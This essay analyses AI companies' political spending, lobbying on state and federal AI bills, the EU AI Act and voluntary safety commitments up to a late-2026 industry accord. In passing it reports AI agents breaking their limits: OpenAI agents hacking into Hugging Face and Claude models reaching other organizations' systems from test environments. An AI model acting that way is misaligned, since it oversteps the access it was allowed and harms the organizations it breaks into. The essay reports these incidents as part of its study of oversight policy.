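In 2025 Greg and Anna Brockman also gave a combined $25 million of their own money, not OpenAI's, to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC that supports President Trump. Federal law bars companies with federal contracts from giving to super PACs that work on federal elections, but lets their executives give as much of their own money as they like. The ban may be one reason Anthropic attached its condition to its $40 million.

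An executive's gift can conflict with the company's stated position. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked California to toughen a law it had once fought, and asked Congress for mandatory federal rules, while Brockman was funding a campaign to override state AI laws. So it would be wrong to count the Brockmans' $50 million to the two super PACs as OpenAI's spending, or to infer from it what OpenAI's lobbyists ask for.

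But an official who receives the money knows where Brockman works. OpenAI also benefits if the gift makes officials more willing to listen to him, even if nobody there asked him to make it. If OpenAI wanted to separate its position from his donation, it could publicly oppose Leading the Future's position on a particular bill and have its lobbyists tell legislators the same. Anthropic's position is clearer because the company gave its own money to Public First Action and explained why. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the same cause.

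### What the money bought

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's political spending buys policy. The group, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million that AI developers and the industry's leaders gave to affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. It says the industry's gifts around Trump's 2025 inauguration produced clear returns, and that the industry then turned to Congress for more.

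The Trump administration gave much of the industry what it wanted in 2025, including the December order against state AI laws, but Trump's advisers already favoured light regulation. When Leading the Future launched, it said it would align itself with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Because the network was following the administration's policy at that point, it is difficult to argue that its money had created the policy. The Brockmans' gift also did not stop the White House from asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, though the White House treated OpenAI more leniently than Anthropic.

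Votes in Congress raise the same difficulty, because donors prefer to give to people who already agree with them. Suppose that 60 out of 100 legislators oppose strict AI rules, and that a super PAC supports only those 60. If all 100 vote according to their existing views, the votes will match the super PAC's spending perfectly, even though the money didn't change any of them.

Researchers have tried for decades to get around this problem. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes. In about three out of four cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make legislators less supportive. These studies mostly covered ordinary contributions, which the law caps at a few thousand dollars per candidate, and an $8 million attack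 might have a very different effect. Because they looked at recorded votes, the studies would also miss changes to a bill's definitions or deadlines, which lobbyists often seek long before anyone votes.

Failed bills are also weak evidence of lobbying's influence. Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills introduced, so most of the 99 AI bills would have died even if no AI company had employed a lobbyist. The industry has an easy job when it only wants Congress to do nothing, but Leading the Future's main goal was a federal law to override state rules. After more than a year and $37.6 million, it still didn't have one. The new Congress also looks less likely to pass such a law on the industry's terms.

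The companies' money has demonstrably bought them only meetings, advance knowledge of what legislators were planning, and plenty of advertising. It may also have bought changes to the wording of bills, but outsiders could establish this only by comparing successive drafts with what lobbyists had asked for. They usually can't, because the disclosure law doesn't make lobbyists report their requests.

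### When a threat is enough

A super PAC can also influence legislators without spending anything. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan modelled an interest group that tells a politician it will fund her opponent unless she does what it wants. If she gives in, the group doesn't have to pay. A researcher who looked only at spending would see almost nothing and wrongly conclude that the group was weak.

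Leading the Future was well placed to make such threats. Politicians had just watched it spend $8.2 million on one state legislator, and it still had $31 million in July 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That was enough for nearly four more attacks at the same price. A member of Congress who sponsored a strict AI bill alone would have had good reason to expect one of them. If 40 members sponsored it together, each would face only about a one-in-ten risk. The threat therefore works best on legislators who act separately, and a bill's supporters can weaken it by recruiting many sponsors before announcing the bill.

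The threat of election spending works only if legislators believe it, and the 2026 results made it less believable. Bores came close to winning, and Andrews won partly by campaigning against her opponent's donors. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia, who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized AI super PAC money in his state Senate campaign and won.

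The Bores race may still have discouraged some cautious legislators from sponsoring AI bills in 2026. Bores lost despite $15 million in support from Public First, which few sponsors of AI bills can count on. Campaign finance filings would not record a decision not to sponsor a bill, but researchers could check whether legislators in competitive primaries sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025 than colleagues in safe seats did. They would also have to account for the growing unpopularity of AI, which gave the same legislators a reason to sponsor more.

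## Which laws do the companies ask for, and who would make them?

An AI company can't easily build a separate model for Illinois, so a strict law in one large state often affects what the company does everywhere. Leading the Future's main goal is a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Such a law would therefore change both how much the companies have to do and who makes the rules.

The same federal requirements can strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on whether states may have stricter ones. Suppose one large state requires outside audits, two states require published safety plans, and the other 47 require nothing. Any company that does business in the first state needs an audit. Congress then passes a law that requires only published plans. If the federal law is a ceiling, 47 states gain a rule, but the audits end and the companies have less to do than before. If it is a floor,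 the audits continue.

### The argument about fifty different laws

Companies and their allies in Congress say that fifty sets of state rules would waste money and slow down American developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors said in July 2026 that they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. A patchwork does impose costs, especially on small companies with few lawyers.

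But the state laws on frontier models hardly conflict. Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). They differ in details. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. A company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline. There would be a much better reason for a single rule if one state required what another forbade. The companies may reasonably fear that later laws will conflict, but Congress could wait to act until they do.

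Supporters of state laws reply that state legislatures are the only ones in the United States to have acted. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen urged the Senate not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The coalition asked for a federal floor with mandatory audits and safety standards that the government, not the companies, would set. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, published the letter (ARI, 2026).

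Bullock's case for federal law is stronger than the patchwork argument. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to define it. The companies choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by giving companies the least trouble. Under a federal law, the Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards. California's transparency law has a similar weakness. Bullock says xAI complies with it by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. These weaknesses are a reason for a federal law, but not for barring states from adding to it.

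### How the state laws became milder

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier risks.

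Anthropic asked for changes to Wiener's bill, and he made several. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it, even though it would have covered his company xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

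Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which focuses on transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked this focus partly to the controversy over SB 1047, whose liability rules the new bill left out. Before the final vote, legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had joined Europe's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. Newsom signed SB 53 in September without that exemption, and Meta then called the law a positive step.

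New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment reported. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes removed the ban, steeply cut the maximum fines, and brought the text much closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

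By the end of 2025, the two states mostly required things that the leading companies already did voluntarily, such as publishing a safety framework. The laws still matter, because a company can no longer withdraw its framework when it becomes inconvenient. But neither state kept the stricter requirements on audits, liability and dangerous releases. An audit requirement returned in May 2026, when Illinois passed SB 315.

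### Washington's attempts to stop the states

In spring 2025, the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, with no federal safety standard to replace those laws. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for federal preemption that March. Dario Amodei publicly called the ten-year ban too blunt. Business groups such as the Consumer Technology Association supported the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

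Republicans were divided over the moratorium. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the senators most opposed to it, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to remove it, CFO Dive reported. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save it with a compromise, but the compromise failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Inside Privacy). Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

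The President's executive order of December 2025 followed those defeats. An early draft argued that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* found that this argument closely resembled one published two months earlier by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders help fund Leading the Future. Lawyers have used the same argument against state laws for more than a century, so the resemblance doesn't prove that officials copied the firm.

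Federal agencies have published little in response to the order. It gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list the state laws it objected to, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on AI outputs. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that neither agency did so on time. Republican state lawmakers also objected, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described a letter from them and their growing tension with the White House.

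The order's Justice Department task force had more effect in Colorado. xAI sued the state over one of its laws on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado then replaced the law, so no court had to decide whether it was constitutional.

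### Audits in exchange for a three-year freeze

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, offered frontier safety rules in return for preemption. The rules applied mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, each of these developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CAISI would license outside auditors to check whether each company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

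Fines could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. That is nearly three-quarters of the annual revenue of a company just above the threshold, but less than 2% for a company that takes in $20 billion. The largest developers might therefore worry more about the injunctions that federal and state attorneys general could seek.

Bullock called this the best federal framework yet proposed, but he found a gap in the audits. CAISI could punish a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. But it isn't clear that CAISI could act if the auditor found the company's safeguards inadequate and the company ignored the finding.

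In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still enforce laws about using or deploying AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would override California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

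Bullock expects courts to read the freeze more broadly than the sponsors did. The draft defines development to include training a model and deciding, before release, whether it is safe enough. Judges usually consider what a state law does in practice, not just what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court treated the ban as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. A state might ban chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves and call this a rule about use. If companies could comply only by retraining their models, a court might strike the ban down by the same reasoning. Bullock is unsure whether child safety laws of this kind would survive.

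He is even more concerned about laws that states haven't passed yet. If the freeze ran from 2027 to 2029, it would cover three years in which models will probably become much more capable. The draft would therefore have traded a lot of future state law for audits with uncertain force.

The table shows how people reacted. Most of the positions come from Roll Call and from the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

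| Who | Position on the June draft |
|---|---|
| Republican sponsors Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin; Democratic sponsors Lori Trahan, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters | For |
| Information Technology Industry Council (trade association) | Praised it |
| NetChoice (technology industry group) | Objected that the audits could expose trade secrets |
| Alliance for Secure AI (safety group) | Liked the audits, opposed the freeze |
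| Americans for Responsible Innovation; Tech Oversight Project | Opposed the freeze for turning a state floor into a federal ceiling |
| Public Citizen | Warned that the rules would mean little without federal staff to enforce them |
| Teachers' and flight attendants' union leaders | "Hard no" |
| House Democrats' AI commission | Rejected it as too weak for the moment |
| Chip Roy (conservative Republican) | Called preemption a "non-starter" |

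Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was also sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The sponsors had hoped that each side would accept what it disliked to get what it wanted, but they lost the support of the safety groups over the freeze and of part of the industry over the audits.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, kept the audits and narrowed the preemption to frontier safety laws, leaving child safety laws alone. So critics had won a real change in seven weeks. The House still hadn't voted on the bill. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

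### OpenAI's approach

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that some policy was good but "it's easy for it to go too far", according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). At the same hearing he pushed back against mandatory testing before release, as Tampa Free Press' *US Warned* reported. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory federal rules again, though Altman still wanted the government to test models without requiring approval.

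OpenAI supported private talks among Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. At one point the three were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The first demand would have made the bill stricter and the second milder, so the delay can't be attributed solely to Anthropic's concern for safety or to its self-interest.

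Altman met Cruz on 29 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Klobuchar promised the next day to move "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). People close to the negotiations said in September that much of their motivation came from the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. They also saw the bill as the only realistic chance to pass AI safety legislation before the midterms, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

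OpenAI still supported the talks more than any other company. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the outcome would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). No law had passed by the time the midterms were over. Nobody outside the talks could check the bill's text, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that the bill was weak. But a company that backs a bill before the public can read it gets credit for supporting regulation without having to defend any of the bill's clauses.

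OpenAI was also seeking state laws. Lehane calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism", Stan reported. If California, New York and a few other large states pass nearly identical laws, companies have something close to a national standard without an act of Congress. They can then ask Congress to adopt the same text. This would explain why OpenAI asked California to toughen a law it had once fought. A company can accept a somewhat stricter state law if it expects that law to become the national model, and helping to write the law gives it more influence over that model.

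The strategy could still leave the public better off. Matching state laws would be far better than a moratorium with no federal standard, and each state would keep the power to go further. The risk is that Congress later copies the states' shared text into federal law and bars states from exceeding it. OpenAI's state campaign would then have largely the same result as the federal preemption that its president funds super PACs to promote.

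### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On 16 October Politico revealed a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Its main clauses, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), were these:

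- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.
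- Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and examine companies periodically. The companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.
- Federal law would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not child safety laws. States also couldn't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, either by statute or through their courts.

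Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Bullock repeated his objection to the Illinois law, that auditors would compete to be cheap and undemanding. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI noted that the draft required judges to consider the harm from blocking a model but not from leaving it on sale. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

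The summer's incidents show how high the threshold was. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in known damage. To block the model afterwards, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that something far worse was imminent. Florida's request for an order against OpenAI's development of new models might also have failed, insofar as it rested on catastrophic risk, because the draft would have barred state courts from granting orders on that ground.

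Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published policy framework in legislative language. He agreed to revise the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage threshold came from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider it. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models in an emergency, as they can with urgent dangers at work, but with a safeguard against abuse. The government would keep its export controls and other national security powers.

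Mowshowitz, an AI writer who generally favours strict safety rules, replied that the workplace comparison supports a stronger power. Under that law, he noted, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer knows about the request. He thought an AI law should work the same way, with the model taken down before the case is argued.

After its experience with Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to check the Commerce Department, which could explain the draft's court procedure. It doesn't explain the limits on the states, because no state had taken Anthropic's models off the market. Cimino himself held that Congress should override state safety law only with "a very strong federal standard", and a law that never let Commerce set standards is hard to describe that way.

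On 7 December Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also admitted mistakes. If he is right, the draft is weaker evidence of his own views than critics assumed, but congressional offices had still received it as Anthropic's proposal. Without the leak, they might have used its clauses before any critic could object.

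### Where Congress stands

On 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord, Cruz objected to Democratic senator Mark Warner's bill to create an AI Safety Board. Cruz has favoured lighter rules for years. His 2025 bill would have let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal regulations (Claims Journal, 2025). It would probably have helped Meta and OpenAI, among others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025). He will lose the committee chair in January, when Democrats take over the Senate.

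By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious frontier AI bills, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much the government would do itself.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the proposals, relying on independent auditors and setting no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent evaluators, but it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues compare this requirement to writing the Trump administration's current practice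 into law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government-written standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

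A bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January has to be reintroduced, so all three are effectively proposals for 2027. Even so, the bargaining has changed a lot since June, when Democrats who wanted audits had to offer a freeze on state laws to get a Republican partner. Six months later, the only bipartisan bill of the three is also the strictest, and it contains no freeze. One Republican's support doesn't give it a majority, and the president could still veto it. But a company that wants preemption will probably have to offer much more for it than before.

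### What the companies say and what they support

Each of these companies, or its leader, has publicly called for regulation or for Congress to get involved. Their positions on particular bills are more informative, because a general call for regulation doesn't commit a company to anything.

| Company | Public calls for regulation | Positions on actual laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for powerful models (2023); mandatory federal rules (2026) | Opposed SB 1047; didn't endorse SB 53; welcomed the amended RAISE Act; asked California to toughen a law it had fought; backed the Senate Commerce talks |
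| Anthropic | A rigorous federal law before any preemption; a statutory power to block unsafe models | Gave SB 1047 qualified support after amendments; endorsed SB 53; opposed the 2025 moratorium; objected to parts of the Senate bill; circulated a draft that would override state frontier laws |
| Google | Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate | Opposed SB 1047; asked the White House for federal preemption in 2025 |
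| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2023 that Congress should engage with AI | Opposed SB 1047; called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it |
| SpaceX's AI division (xAI) | Elon Musk has called for an AI regulator for years | Musk supported SB 1047; xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act |

OpenAI, Google and Meta supported regulation in general but opposed the most demanding bill that had a real chance of becoming law. Anthropic's record is better, but it too gave its clearest endorsement to a bill that had lost its audit requirement. Musk backed the strict California bill, and his company later challenged Colorado's law in court. These positions weren't necessarily inconsistent, because the California bill addressed catastrophic risk and the Colorado law addressed discrimination by algorithms.

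A company can have good reasons to oppose a bad bill and still sincerely want a good one. Its sincerity would be easier to believe if it published the text it would accept, including its position on state laws. Outsiders could examine Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it.

### Europe

Companies lobbied the European Union before it adopted its AI Act. In May 2023, about a week after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned Act. He withdrew the threat within days. The following month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The final Act instead set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

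Much of the later argument concerned the code of practice, which independent experts drafted to show developers how to meet those duties. The drafters softened some parts. In the third draft, of March 2025, they moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess to a list of those they could consider. Companies had asked for a narrower code, but the drafters also heard from many other people, so lobbying may not account for the whole change. The Commission published the final version in July 2025, about two months late.

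OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal had limited effect, because Meta still has to obey the Act and gave up only the simplest way to show that it does.

Companies had more success with the timetable. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, would be postponed from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products would be postponed until August 2028.

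The proposal helped frontier developers much less. Their basic duties under the Act had applied since August 2025, and the Commission didn't propose to postpone them. A bank or hospital that uses AI would gain more from the delay than OpenAI would.

European rules also weaken the complaint about a patchwork of American state laws. CSIS found that the American laws and the European code largely agree on what developers should do, including incident reporting. A company that has signed the European code's safety chapter has already done much of the work needed to comply with California's law. The EU's rules can cover more models, however, because the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

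## Do voluntary safety commitments work?

The first American attempt to govern frontier AI was a set of eight voluntary safety commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has still not passed such a law, so the commitments have outlasted Biden's presidency and his executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded.

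The companies promised to let internal and external "red teams" attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about dangers, to protect their model weights and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. But the first seven companies made these promises only for models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, and the September group only for models more powerful than each company's own best, so a company could release a weaker model untested without breaking its promises.

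### Checking the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. For example, a company got a point for empowering its trust and safety team only if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole group settled their disagreements, many of which came from the vague wording of the commitments.

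The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Apple got 4, or 13%. Among the other companies that later signed the Accord, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%. xAI has no score because it never made the 2023 commitments.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. This matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero here, and the average was 17%. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%, but that can't be right. None of the other five companies got all three points, so the average could be at most 21%.)

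Companies did better where a promise also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would have advertised anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. But half the companies didn't make models that produce either, and most of those got full marks because the promise didn't apply to them.

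The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Apple may have tested its models thoroughly without saying so, while another company may have published an excellent policy and ignored it. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could say nothing about the other seven without breaking its word. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But Wang and colleagues point out that for each security question, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably reveal more.

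It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything, because nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, probably because the early signers already worked roughly as the commitments described. For the study, researchers went through hundreds of company documents about a year and a half after the first promises and could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments or asked for progress reports.

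Companies made more demanding promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would define in advance how much risk was too much and add safeguards to keep a model below that threshold. If they couldn't, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, promised a final version within three months, and published it that August. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and neither it nor xAI was penalised.

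### The Accord, clause by clause

The Accord is one page of text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and a page of signatures. President Trump signed it, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although both companies made the 2023 commitments and develop their own models.

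The signatories wrote that companies training and deploying frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes these layers and covers most of the accord's text.

**Internal controls.** Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer wants) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also to ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This provision responds to the summer's incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test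 environments, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. But for dangers such as biological weapons, the companies promised only to monitor. The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, which makes it weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments.

Each company is to empower an **internal review team** to make sure that the controls work as intended and that problems get fixed. The team's effectiveness depends largely on whether executives listen to it. As Basu noted, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord has no rule for handling disagreements between the team and executives.

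Each company is to "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company itself decides what the controls are intended to do, so a filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests would pass if it caught half. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would have had auditors also judge whether a company's safety framework was good enough.

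**An independent board committee** is to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Directors can overrule a chief executive, so this could be the most powerful of the four. It will be less powerful at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024, with authority to delay a release, but the company's agents still got into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not notice at first.

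The word "should" leaves it unclear whether the companies have promised anything, but in the closing lines the signatories declare that each company is committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them. The companies therefore promised to have four arrangements in place, but promised very little about what those arrangements must achieve.

The Accord includes no penalty for breaking the promise and names nobody to enforce it. It also doesn't require the companies to publish the audits, or even the auditors' names. The 2023 commitments went further on this point, since public reporting was one of the eight. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

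The signatories also wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This doesn't oblige them to support any bill, and people at the signing read the document very differently. Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks seemed to consider the matter more settled, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

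### The December deadlines

The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, the companies agreed on some when they met the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table lists the dates from Stan (2026), *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, and the matters the companies left open.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | What still has no date |
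|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's first report |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The start and end of the audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Completion of the controls, unless the company's own timeline gives one |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Any outside check that the standards are high enough |
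| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check the company's compliance | Repair of any problems the committee finds |

The companies were more cautious about the committee than about the rest. They "committed" to having the minimum standards in place by the end of January but "will aim" to have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

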